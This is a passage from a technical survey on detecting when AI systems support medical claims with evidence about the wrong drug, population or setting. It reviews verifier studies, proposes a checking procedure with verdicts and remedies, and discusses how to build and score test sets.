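| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 50% | 55% |

All four models accepted both true and false claims more often when given the passages. For three of them, acceptance rose more for false claims than for true ones. With GPT-4, it rose by 24 percentage points for false claims and 5 for true ones. Acceptance of false claims had more room to rise, though, because it started near zero.

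Those low starting figures are probably due partly to memorization, since the models may have seen published fact-checks of the same claims during training. They would not have that help with a new false claim.

Telling language models to look for faults did not solve the problem, because in preliminary experiments they found fallacies in 78% to 99% of the true claims as well as 85% to 99% of the false ones. The models were asked which fallacies applied, which implied that at least one did. Nearly every study differs somehow from the claim it supports, so a model that has to find a difference will usually find one. The models were not asked whether the difference was serious enough to change the conclusion, which reviewers using GRADE have to judge.

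Models also had trouble identifying the specific gaps the fact-checkers had raised. With the best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo found at least one gap for 50% of the claims and found 25% of all the gaps. With the simple paraphrases, its best results were 62% and 33%. The true figures may be higher, because the scoring gave no credit for valid gaps missing from the annotations, and the model that matched answers to the annotations was only about 80% accurate. GPT-3.5 did better when it read one passage at a time (36% of claims) than when it read them all together (21%).

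All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Zyskind's 2026 tests, in which AI systems checked papers one at a time, suggest that newer models can do much better on a similar task. However, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports that abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical papers, helped models check biomedical claims when the abstracts matched what the claim needed, but distracted the models otherwise. That result comes from a single retrieval system.

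### Evidence about the wrong drug

A system can also answer a question about one drug using retrieved documents about another. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, point out that such an answer can pass every standard check because its citations are real and it agrees closely with those documents.

In a test of 13 models under conditions designed to provoke this error, the error rate at the worst setting ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Extra training on medical text raised the rate, which reached 86.7% in models with such training.

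Errors were less common in ordinary use. Across 740 drug-disease pairs, a deployed system made this error 7.8% of the time overall and 13.6% of the time for recently approved drugs. There is less published evidence on new drugs, so a search is probably more likely to return documents about older ones.

When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped crediting it to the wrong drug. All the remaining failures were invented claims. Filtering out unsuitable documents is therefore only a partial remedy, because the system must also report when it finds no evidence.

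Models can also confuse drugs when they have no retrieved documents. *What's in a Name?* (2026) asked models about drugs that do not exist, then examined 70 responses that treated an invented drug as real. Of these, 55 contained information traceable to a real drug, often because the model had mistaken the invented name for another name of that drug.

Caruzzo and colleagues also tested a check for whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Against human judgements, its precision was 97.0% (nearly all the answers it flagged were wrong) and its recall was 98.7% (it caught nearly all the wrong answers). If those rates held in the deployed system, among 1,000 answers it would catch 77 of the 78 errors and raise about two false alarms. The check can catch these errors because it uses the question, which most attribution metrics leave out when scoring support.

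### Why populations are harder to check than drug names

A drug usually has a short list of generic and brand names, and both the question and the abstract are likely to include one of them. A program can look up the names and check whether they refer to the same drug. If they don't, the difference will usually matter.

Trial participants may match the reader on some characteristics and differ on others. Either the abstract or the question may leave out the characteristics that matter.

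Even after a complete comparison, the checker must still judge whether a difference would change the effect. Differences in population usually do not change relative effects, so a program that flagged all of them would raise many more false alarms than one that flagged every difference in drug.

A population check would also be harder to evaluate. People can normally agree on whether two names refer to the same drug, but in Llewellyn and colleagues' tests, agreement on whether a population applied was very low. Without an agreed answer, a precision of, say, 97.0% would mean little.

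A program could check some differences in population almost as easily as a drug name, such as whether a study involved people, animals or cells, and whether the participants were adults or children. Checking these along with the names of the drug and the virus would expose the hydroxychloroquine claim. It would not catch the later claims based on the 1980 opioid letter, which concerned human patients and the right class of drug but a different setting and length of treatment.

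### Errors that a medical verifier accepted

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed both the claims that a verifier rejected and a sample of those it accepted. They were checking whether the verifier's verdicts were correct, which developers often assume when they report how well a system works.

The researchers wrote 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered them from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims. They ran every question three times with each of four search methods, 1,920 runs in total.

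#### Accepted claims

A practising internist reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five errors. One claim widened a rule on low-risk exercise eligibility by adding genotypes, a stated mismatch. Two gave the same wrong threshold for a fast atrial heart rate, one left 130 mmHg out of a blood pressure target, and one made a recommendation sound stronger than it was.

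The sample deliberately included 11 claims that a second model, also GPT-5.4, had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). One scope error in 100 claims is too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

The second model refuted three of the five wrong claims and labeled a fourth unverifiable, so disagreement between models is a useful warning sign. However, the check was not fully independent, because the second model had also written the answers.

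#### Rejected claims

The rejected claims give a better idea of how common scope errors are. After grouping repeats, the researchers confirmed 59 distinct errors among them. Six (10%) applied a correct statement to a broader or narrower population than the guideline specified, while 25 were wrong numbers. These counts include only errors that the verifier flagged at least once, so if scope errors are harder to spot than wrong numbers, their true share is higher than 10%.

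Fewer than half of the verifier's 606 rejections were right:

| What the researchers found | Rejections |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

The 37 rejections in the last row show why a checker should record dates.

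False alarms did damage because the system acted on them automatically. In 15 of the 75 distinct cases where the verifier wrongly rejected a claim, a rewrite made a correct statement incorrect. Judgements about population are likely to be less reliable than judgements about numbers, so showing a suspected mismatch to the user or a reviewer would be safer than rewriting the claim automatically.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, a figure that counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. Their estimate of the verifier's miss rate implies about 450 more errors among the claims it accepted (95% confidence interval 95 to 963), so the true share of faulty answers is probably a good deal higher.

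A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Restricting the search to the right guideline and section raised the number caught over three runs from 42 to 47. The researchers could apply this filter because they knew which section each question came from, but a public chatbot would have to infer the section.

#### The patients in the questions

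This system could not catch most implied mismatches. Of the 160 questions, 100 described a patient and asked how a guideline applied. But the system automatically labelled claims about the patient "unverifiable" and compared only general statements with the guideline. If an answer quoted a treatment rule correctly but applied it to a patient who did not meet its conditions, the verifier could accept the rule without comparing it with the patient. The 3.2% miss rate does not measure this error, because the internist judged whether each claim was clinically correct, not whether it suited the patient.

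### Med-V1 and the score of zero

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to judge whether an article's title and abstract support a claim. The models give a score from −2 for strong contradiction to +2 for strong agreement, and write an explanation for each score. Both averaged about 73% accuracy across five biomedical benchmarks, similar to GPT-5 and other much larger models.

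Under the verification prompt, the model should note the difference and give a score of 0 if an article describes different subjects, interventions or measurements from those in the claim.

Articles that are irrelevant or offer too little information also score 0, so the scores can't be used to count scope errors. The rule also applies regardless of how much a difference matters. Read strictly, it would give 0 to a trial in men cited for a claim about women, and to the warfarin trials that reviewers used as indirect evidence about dialysis patients. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not assess whether findings generalize.

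The written explanations may be more useful than the scores for catching indirectness. If the model follows its instructions, the explanation will include the difference, and a second program or a person could then judge whether it matters. Jin and colleagues did not test this use.

The meaning of 0 also affects two of their findings. They used Med-V1 to check citations that GPT-4o and GPT-5 had written from memory, and counted every score of 0 or below as a hallucination. Across the five ordinary citation styles they tried, GPT-5's hallucination rate was 45% to 53% among citations they could match to a real article. Some of the citations counted as hallucinations may have pointed to useful evidence about a slightly different population.

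They also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines. It rated 54% of the cited articles as supporting the guideline's statement and 5% as contradicting it. Annotators reviewed 100 of the apparent contradictions and confirmed 32 as misattributions. The remaining 41% or so of the citations scored 0, and the annotators reviewed none of these. Most citations to studies of the wrong population should be in that group, along with citations to articles that support the statement in their full text but not in their abstract.

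### Predicting reviewers' ratings

Software can also learn to predict how human reviewers would rate evidence. Šuster and colleagues trained a system called EvidenceGRADEr on their collection of 13,440 Cochrane ratings. It used statistics and text from each review to predict which of GRADE's five problems had led the reviewers to downgrade the evidence.

The table gives its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, and, for comparison, the score of a program that always answers "yes". That score follows from the number of times reviewers reported each problem.

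| Problem | Times reviewers rated down | F1 if the answer is always "yes" | F1 for EvidenceGRADEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 7,969 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 7,377 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Inconsistency | 2,208 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Indirectness | 1,388 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Publication bias | 667 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Šuster and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last three rows mainly to rarity, which left the system fewer examples to learn from. Adding partly labelled examples to the training data raised the score for indirectness from 0.11 to 0.41, which supports this explanation. Rarity also lowers the score a program can get by guessing. The system's gain over always answering "yes" was far larger for indirectness than for risk of bias, even though its score for indirectness was lower.

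Much of that gain came from text the reviewers wrote, including their abstracts and conclusions. Without any text, the score for indirectness fell to 0.24, only slightly above the score for always answering "yes". The system may therefore have relied on the reviewers' comments about how well the evidence applied. A program that checks a chatbot's citations would usually have no such comments to read.

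The inputs also had no separate fields for the target population and the population studied, so the system could not compare the two directly to judge indirectness. More examples would not resolve disagreements between reviewers. Those disagreements matter here because, as Šuster and colleagues note, indirectness seems to require more judgement than the other problems.

Large language models have not clearly done better at grading evidence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), 22 openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters rated the strength of the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale and did no better than chance. A simple statistical model that used their internal activations had a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but it relied largely on the claims' wording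 and did not carry over to new topics.

This was a hard test, because the models were given only the claim and none of the studies behind it. It also did little to test whether they could detect indirectness, because 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims got their grade from an automatic score for risk of bias in a single trial. That score does not depend on which people the reader is asking about.

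## Assembling a check and testing it

A check for evidence about the wrong population or setting can run in six steps: fix the target, fill the slots, list the differences, ask whether each difference plausibly changes the effect, assign a verdict, and choose a remedy. These steps combine GRADE's way of judging indirectness with causal reasoning about when results transfer. The combination is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

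The scheme uses five verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Closest GRADE rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The study matches the target, apart from trivial details | No level down |
| Indirect, little consequence | Something differs, but nobody has a good reason to expect a different effect | No level down |
| Indirect, serious consequence | A named difference probably changes the effect enough to make the claim wrong or misleading | One or two levels down |
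| Cannot tell | The claim could be right or wrong, depending on a named fact that is missing | None |
| Unrelated | The finding has no bearing on the claim | None, because reviewers would leave the study out |

GRADE reviewers would not rate down evidence labelled either "direct" or "indirect, little consequence". Separate labels are still useful because a reader can see that the checker found a difference and can dispute the decision to ignore it.

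"Cannot tell" has a precedent in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in several languages. Under its instructions, evaluators judge whether an answer contains demographic bias or advice that may not suit some patients, and mark "maybe" if they can't tell from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

Imagining that the study had found the opposite helps separate indirect evidence from unrelated evidence. If the warfarin trials had shown no extra bleeding, doctors would have worried less about mechanical heart valves in dialysis patients, so the trials are indirect evidence. Evidence about Berlin's nightlife is unrelated to which city is the capital of Germany, because no finding about the nightlife would change anyone's mind about the capital.

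### A claim about nursing-home residents

Suppose a nursing-home doctor asks an AI system whether to give the residents a drug against heart attacks. The system replies, "The drug prevents about two heart attacks per 100 nursing-home residents." It cites the invented trial in which the drug reduced events by an average of 1.9 per 100 patients overall but increased them in older patients. In this example, the events are heart attacks and "older" means 75 or over.

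#### Fix the target

The system should write down the target before it searches. Here the target is the drug's effect, compared with no drug, on future heart attacks among the residents of one home. The claim also mentions nursing-home residents, so any mismatch in population will be with the group the claim names. The doctor didn't mention ages, but the home's records show that 80% of the residents are 75 or over.

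A model that fills in the target may add details that nobody gave it. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports that, across 47 models answering medical questions, a prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion raised the share of responses that introduced an unstated patient demographic from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most of these additions were harmless, and models attributed a characteristic to the specific patient in only 0.71% of responses. But an invented age or illness in the target would make every later step unreliable. A simple safeguard is to require a quotation from the user for each slot. The record can also include reasonable inferences, such as that nursing-home residents are mostly old, if the system marks them as inferences.

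#### Fill the slots

The checker then fills in the same slots for the trial, using the full text where possible. Suppose the trial enrolled Danish outpatients aged 50 to 85, 30% of whom were 75 or over, and excluded anyone with severe kidney disease. Participants took the drug or a placebo every day.

#### List the differences and ask whether they matter

The two sets of slots differ in four places. For each difference, the checker records whether it could change the effect and what evidence there is for thinking so.

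| Difference | Could it change the effect? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of residents are 75 or over, compared with 30% of trial patients | Yes, it could reverse it | The trial's own results by age |
| The trial excluded severe kidney disease, which some residents have | Possibly, if the kidneys clear the drug | Studies of how the body handles the drug |
| Staff hand out the residents' tablets, while trial patients took their own | Slightly, because residents may miss fewer doses | Common sense |
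| The trial was in Denmark and the home is in Wales | Probably not | No known reason |

The evidence column matters because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any difference. Results for separate groups within the same study are usually the best evidence, followed by studies of similar treatments and then by biology. Group results are stronger evidence if the researchers planned the comparison in advance. Suppose they did so here, and the gap between the age groups is too large to explain by chance.

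Some systems measure resemblance instead of making this judgement. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system for psychiatry that weights each study by how well its participants match the patient. For age, the system assumes a normal distribution with the study's mean and standard deviation, and uses the height of the curve at the patient's age. If a study's mean is 60 and its standard deviation is 10, the age factor for an 82-year-old patient is about 9% of the factor for a 60-year-old.

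This calculation takes little compute and needs no medical knowledge. But it lowers the weight by the same amount whether age reverses the drug's effect or doesn't change it, so although resemblance is a reasonable way to find differences, it works poorly for deciding which ones matter.

#### Assign a verdict

The nursing-home claim gets the label "indirect, serious consequence". With 80% of residents in the older group, the trial's results imply about 1.6 more heart attacks per 100 residents, so the claim is wrong about the direction of the effect.

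The most serious difference between the evidence and the claim should decide the verdict. The checker doesn't yet know how the drug affects people with severe kidney disease. That alone might have led to a verdict of "cannot tell", but the difference in age already undermines the claim.

A verdict belongs to a claim and a target, not to a study. The same trial would get all five verdicts in answer to different questions:

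| Question | Verdict on the trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drug help outpatients like those in the trial? | Direct | The populations match |
| Does it help similar outpatients in Norway? | Indirect, little consequence | Nobody has a reason to expect a different effect |
| Does it help the residents of this nursing home? | Indirect, serious consequence | Most residents are in the age group that the drug harmed |
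| Does it help the patients on a hospital ward? | Cannot tell | Nobody has said how old they are |
| Does it relieve back pain? | Unrelated | The trial counted heart attacks |

### Choosing a remedy

The checker can narrow the claim to fit the source, add a caveat, search for direct evidence or withhold the claim. For the nursing home, these would look as follows:

| Remedy | What the system does |
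|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | Writes, "In one trial, patients aged 75 or over had about three more heart attacks per 100 with the drug than without it" |
| Add a caveat | Writes, "The drug prevented about two heart attacks per 100 trial patients, but most were under 75, and older patients had more heart attacks with it" |
| Search for direct evidence | Looks for trials in nursing homes and checks whatever it finds |
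| Withhold the claim | Writes, "The search found no trial of this drug in nursing-home residents" |

Narrowing the claim works best here because the trial included many people of the right age, but the system has to narrow it to the relevant group. "The drug prevented about two heart attacks per 100 trial patients" also fits the source, but it would still suggest to this doctor that the drug helps, so the mismatch would remain by implication.

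A useful caveat includes the specific difference in population or setting and the direction in which it probably shifts the result. The doctor would learn nothing from "These findings may not apply to everyone," because that is true of every study.

Withholding is the worst choice in this case because it would hide a warning that the drug may harm most of the residents. It makes more sense when the sources are unrelated and a further search finds nothing useful. If the verdict is "cannot tell", the system can ask for the missing fact or answer conditionally. If a difference matters little, the system should spend at most a few words on it.

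Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, suggest choosing between the milder remedies by hedging when the evidence is mixed and narrowing the scope when the support is narrow. The nursing-home claim needs narrowing, because "the drug may prevent heart attacks in residents" would be more cautious but still misleading.

Anything the system writes should go through the check again, because in the cardiology system that Masimov and colleagues tested, automatic rewriting sometimes turned correct statements into incorrect ones.

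### Design choices

#### Full text or abstract

Full text is the better default because exclusions and results by age often appear nowhere else. AI systems may not open the sources they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 with web search opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and that reading the full documents could reduce overstatement.

To save work, a checker could use abstracts to reject obvious mismatches, such as animal studies cited to support claims about people, and read only the remaining papers in full. If only the abstract is available, the checker should mark a verdict of "direct" as provisional.

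#### One model or several

Splitting the work into separate passes probably matters more than using different models. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), for example, the researchers used GPT-6 Astra to search for explanations of patterns in tissue samples. In a separate pass, also with a model's help, they checked whether the citations were accurate, whether the evidence supported each explanation, and whether it applied to the population and tissue they were studying.

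Singha Roy and colleagues go further by having one agent search the cited documents for evidence that supports a claim and another search for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then reads both collections, grouped by topic, and scores the claim from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. The sceptical agent would be well suited to listing differences, but it should not also decide whether they matter, because models told to look for faults tend to find them in nearly everything.

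A model may also identify a problem when asked about it but fail to account for it when weighing evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, showed GPT-5.5 two papers and asked which came from a different trial than the evidence it already had. It answered correctly every time for all three medical claims in the main test. But when asked in a separate call to weigh the evidence, it always counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation.

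For one of these claims, the researchers then told GPT-5.5 how the two papers were related, and the error disappeared. The same information did not help a small Qwen model. This suggests that the program should pass the list of differences to the model that assigns the verdict, rather than rely on that model to find them again. The program should also group papers by trial, because otherwise five reports of one trial in the wrong population may look like five separate studies.

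The wording of the question also affects how well a check works. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took claims that a cited passage justified and paired each with a slightly stronger version that the passage did not justify. When four models were asked a standard question about support, they failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2% of pairs. Asking whether the passage justified the strength of the claim cut this to 24.5%. Naming the specific ways a claim can be too strong did not reduce it further, so the improvement came from asking about strength at all.

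Asking narrow questions is also safer than asking for one overall grade, because the models Tayebi Arasteh tested graded evidence no better than chance.

#### The target in the search or only in the check

Putting the target population in the search query to find direct evidence can push out better sources. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* describes a test in which researchers changed the patients' demographic details in medical exam questions. The three systems that retrieve documents were much more sensitive to the changes than the two language models that answer without them. The retrieval systems often replaced clinically relevant documents with papers that matched the patient's demographics but not the medical problem. Filtering the search results afterwards only partly fixed this.

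Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, measured how much the retrieved documents changed when only the patient's race or gender was changed. The overlap ranged from 61% to 76% across models and question sets. Their systems retrieved 15 snippets by default, and two lists of 15 with 70% overlap share about 12 snippets. Overlap doesn't show whether the new snippets were worse, and some questions need different evidence for men and women.

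If the search leaves out the target, the system may miss the one trial in nursing homes. A sensible compromise is to search twice. The first query would contain only the drug and the outcome. The second would add characteristics that might change the effect, such as age over 75, but not race or sex unless there is a reason to include them. The system would pool the results and check every source against the full target. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for wrong-population errors.

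#### When a person decides

Some reviewers already divide the work between models and people in a way that suits this problem. For *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults*, a review of drugs used before inserting a breathing tube, Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the data and at least two researchers verified each extraction. A model also drafted the bias ratings, and a researcher reviewed them. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence themselves, including its indirectness.

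A public chatbot can't have an expert review every answer. Human review is most useful for claims that could lead to serious harm, cases where two passes give different results, and "serious" verdicts that rest only on a model's guess about biology. For other doubtful claims, the system can show the user the difference it found. The nursing-home doctor, for instance, could judge the point about kidney disease better than most reviewers.

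### Why most alarms may be false

Sound citations usually outnumber bad ones, so even an accurate checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 80 of 1,000 citations have a serious mismatch, and a checker flags 90% of the mismatches (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the other citations (its specificity). It will flag 72 of the 80 mismatches and 92 of the 920 other citations, so only 72 of its 164 alarms, or 44%, will be correct.

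The share changes a great deal with the number of mismatches and the specificity. Sensitivity is 90% in every row:

| Mismatches per 1,000 citations | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 80 | 90% | 72 | 92 | 44% |
| 80 | 98% | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| 400 | 90% | 360 | 60 | 86% |

Catching all 80 mismatches would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 44% to 47%, while raising specificity to 98% would bring it to 80%. The check should therefore not flag claims that receive the common verdict of "indirect, little consequence."

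Nobody knows the true number of mismatches. Eighty per 1,000 is close to the rate at which Caruzzo and colleagues' deployed system used evidence about the wrong drug, but population errors may be more or less common. Broader kinds of overstatement can be far more frequent. Singha Roy and colleagues scored the main conclusions in AI research reports and found that the share with material overstatement ranged from about 23% for GPT Luna 5.6 on one set of questions to 93% for Gemini Deep Research on another. These figures include conclusions that ignored conflicting evidence, so they are not rates of population mismatch. They suggest, though, that the same checker could be reliable on one system's answers and raise too many false alarms on another's.

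A second check on the flagged citations would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. If it were equally accurate, 65 correct alarms and 9 false ones would remain, so 88% of the alarms would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 15 of the 80 mismatches, compared with 8 for the first check alone. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

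If more than half of a check's flags are wrong, the check should not delete anything. It could instead start a search for direct evidence, which does little harm if the citation is sound.

### Building a test set

#### Pairs that differ only in population

The most informative test items are pairs that differ only in the population. If one item is sound and the other isn't, but a checker gives both the same verdict, it has missed the difference in population.

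ForceBench, a collection by Wang and colleagues, is the closest existing template. Each of its 198 pairs keeps a cited passage fixed and changes the claim in one respect. Forty pairs change the claim's scope, which includes the study population, jurisdiction and product version. In one example, an answer cites a passage about a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, to support a claim about patients with status epilepticus in general.

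A designer can test for stated mismatches by changing the claim, and for implied ones by keeping the claim and source fixed and changing the question. For example, the sentence "The drug prevented about two heart attacks per 100 trial patients" could answer a question from a doctor with middle-aged outpatients in one item and from the nursing-home doctor in the other.

Pairs are hard to write correctly. Two annotators reviewed all 433 of Wang and colleagues' candidates, and 150 failed. Candidates were rejected if, for example, the passage did support the stronger claim, the pair involved more than one kind of change, or outside knowledge was needed. Krishna and colleagues likewise accepted a claim only if the initial evidence was enough to assess it and the added evidence differed in one clinically important way. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a similar validation step, in which the researchers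 checked that each altered item contained the intended error.

The order in which a model sees two options can outweigh everything else in its choice between them. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues showed 21 models a patient's case and two clinical guidelines, one of which they had altered, and asked which was more trustworthy. In 50 cases they had changed the population, for example by adding that the advice applied equally to children and older people. The models chose correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

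Across all kinds of alteration, GPT-4o Mini picked the first guideline in 478 of 500 cases, so it was right 98.8% of the time when the altered guideline came second and 7.5% when it came first. A test that always put the altered version second would have made this model look nearly perfect. The simplest protection is to run every pair in both orders.

#### Harmless differences

Every test set also needs pairs in which the population changes but the verdict should stay the same. ForceBench has none, because its designers rejected any pair in which the passage supported the stronger claim. A checker that marked down every broader claim would get a perfect score on ForceBench but raise many false alarms in ordinary use.

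Models may well react to harmless details. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers added a short demographic description to medical questions without changing the clinical facts. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The descriptions were deliberately artificial, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use.

A designer has to make sure that the differences assumed to be harmless are harmless. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of advice on how urgently patients need care, changed patients' gender only after removing cases where it plainly mattered. It identified those cases using lists of words in six categories, such as pregnancy, hormones and cancers of the ovary or prostate. A word list is a good start, but it would miss a drug that works differently in women, so someone with medical knowledge should review the remaining cases.

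#### Natural errors

A test set should include both errors written by its designer and errors made by AI systems and human authors, because the designer's errors tend to be more clear-cut. Natural errors can be found in flawed scientific papers and in research reports like those that Singha Roy and colleagues scored, where the high-scoring conclusions are likely to include some that go beyond the people or settings studied.

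*VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that audits each retrieved paper on 11 points, including sample size, missing data and whether the people studied represent the population in the claim. The system then combines the audits into a score for the claim. The test claims came from retracted papers. Across four versions of the evidence, the system's F1 scores were 0.53 to 0.65, higher than those of the four comparison methods.

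One claim that the system wrongly accepted is a good natural example of excessive scope. A retracted paper on clogged arteries stated that low oxygen causes inflammation in "all plaque phenotypes" and referred to a figure, but the figure showed no significant response in early plaques. The system accepted the claim because it read the paper's description and could not examine the figure.

VERIRAG's collection of 100 claims would need additions before it could be used to test a population check, because only about five of the claims are valid. That is far too few to measure false alarms, and a checker that rejected every claim would be right about 95% of the time.

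Its scoring is also a poor model for this purpose. The system averages a paper's results on all the points that apply, so a study of the wrong people could fail one point, pass the other ten and score 0.91 out of 1 for quality. The point about representativeness concerns the study's own claims, so a paper could pass it and still be about the wrong people for a particular reader.

Several existing collections could supply parts of a test set:

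| Source | What it offers | What a designer would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 pairs that differ in scope | Harmless differences and users' questions |
| Krishna and colleagues | Three claims with evidence from inside and outside their scope | Many more claims |
| Gorenshtein and colleagues | 50 guidelines with altered populations | Alterations that don't matter |
| Mohole and colleagues | 100 claims, mostly invalid, with real flaws | Valid claims, and labels for the type of flaw |
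| *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) | 44 systematic reviews of children, adults or older adults, covering about 1,200 studies | Claims, and expert verdicts on whether age matters |

The reviews in *LLMs Do Not See Age* are a promising source of test cases, because a designer could pair a conclusion about adults with a study of children. But they cover nine areas of medicine, so close matches on the same treatment may be scarce.

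#### Expert labels

At least two specialists should label each item without seeing the other's verdict or the model's. Their agreement should appear next to the checker's score, with a separate figure for population. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether to accept a pair (kappa 0.78), but they judged only what a passage supported. Judging whether a difference in population changes an effect is harder, as Llewellyn and colleagues' raters found.

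If specialists still disagree about an item after discussion, it should stay in the set, labeled "contested", but not count toward the checker's score. Forcing a verdict would reward the checker for matching whichever expert had the final word.

Models are not yet a safe substitute for the specialists. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, overall ratings from four models, including ChatGPT o3 and Grok 3, agreed poorly with those of human reviewers. Kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on an older rating tool and from 0.06 to 0.13 on its successor. Newer models may do better, but indirectness may be harder to rate than bias because its rating instructions are less detailed.

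#### Scores

One accuracy figure would hide the errors that matter most, such as calling useful indirect evidence "unrelated". A better report would give these figures separately:

- the share of serious mismatches that the checker flags
- the share of harmless differences that it wrongly flags
- the share of indirect sources that it calls unrelated, and of unrelated sources that it calls indirect
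- the share of pairs in which it gets both verdicts right
- how often it answers "cannot tell", and how often it then names the right missing fact

The second and third figures depend on counting indirect evidence as evidence. In Krishna and colleagues' test, by contrast, positive results from outside a claim's scope should not change the verdict on the claim. GPT-5.5 followed this rule for all three claims about scope. For one claim, about patients who had just responded to their first treatment, it set aside a trial of the cancer drug olaparib in patients who had relapsed. GRADE reviewers might use such a trial at a lower rating if they had nothing better, so a test set should include cases where discarding the source is a mistake.

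 describes why: a model can agree with human reviewers about a trial's risk of bias and still give reasons that nobody can trace to the trial report. A checker that flags the nursing-home claim because the trial was Danish has reached the right verdict by luck. Each reason should therefore come with a passage from the source, and a person should confirm a sample of them.

Small test sets give very uncertain false-alarm rates. If a checker wrongly flags 2 of 100 harmless pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Among 920 sound citations, that range means roughly 2 to 65 false alarms. Running the same 100 pairs again doesn't narrow the range, because repeated calls measure only how consistently a model answers. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues treat each clinical claim as one case, however many times they run it.

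They also fixed their claims, passages and expected answers before running the models, and reported unusable outputs separately. All 550 of GPT-5.5's responses were in the required format, compared with 395 of Llama 3.1 8B's. Omitting unusable outputs without saying so would make a checker look more reliable than it is.

Altered pairs can't show how common mismatches are, because designers choose the pairs to be difficult. To estimate that rate and the share of alarms that will be right, someone has to label a random sample of citations from the system the checker will monitor. The sample must include citations the checker passed, because any mismatches it missed will be among them.
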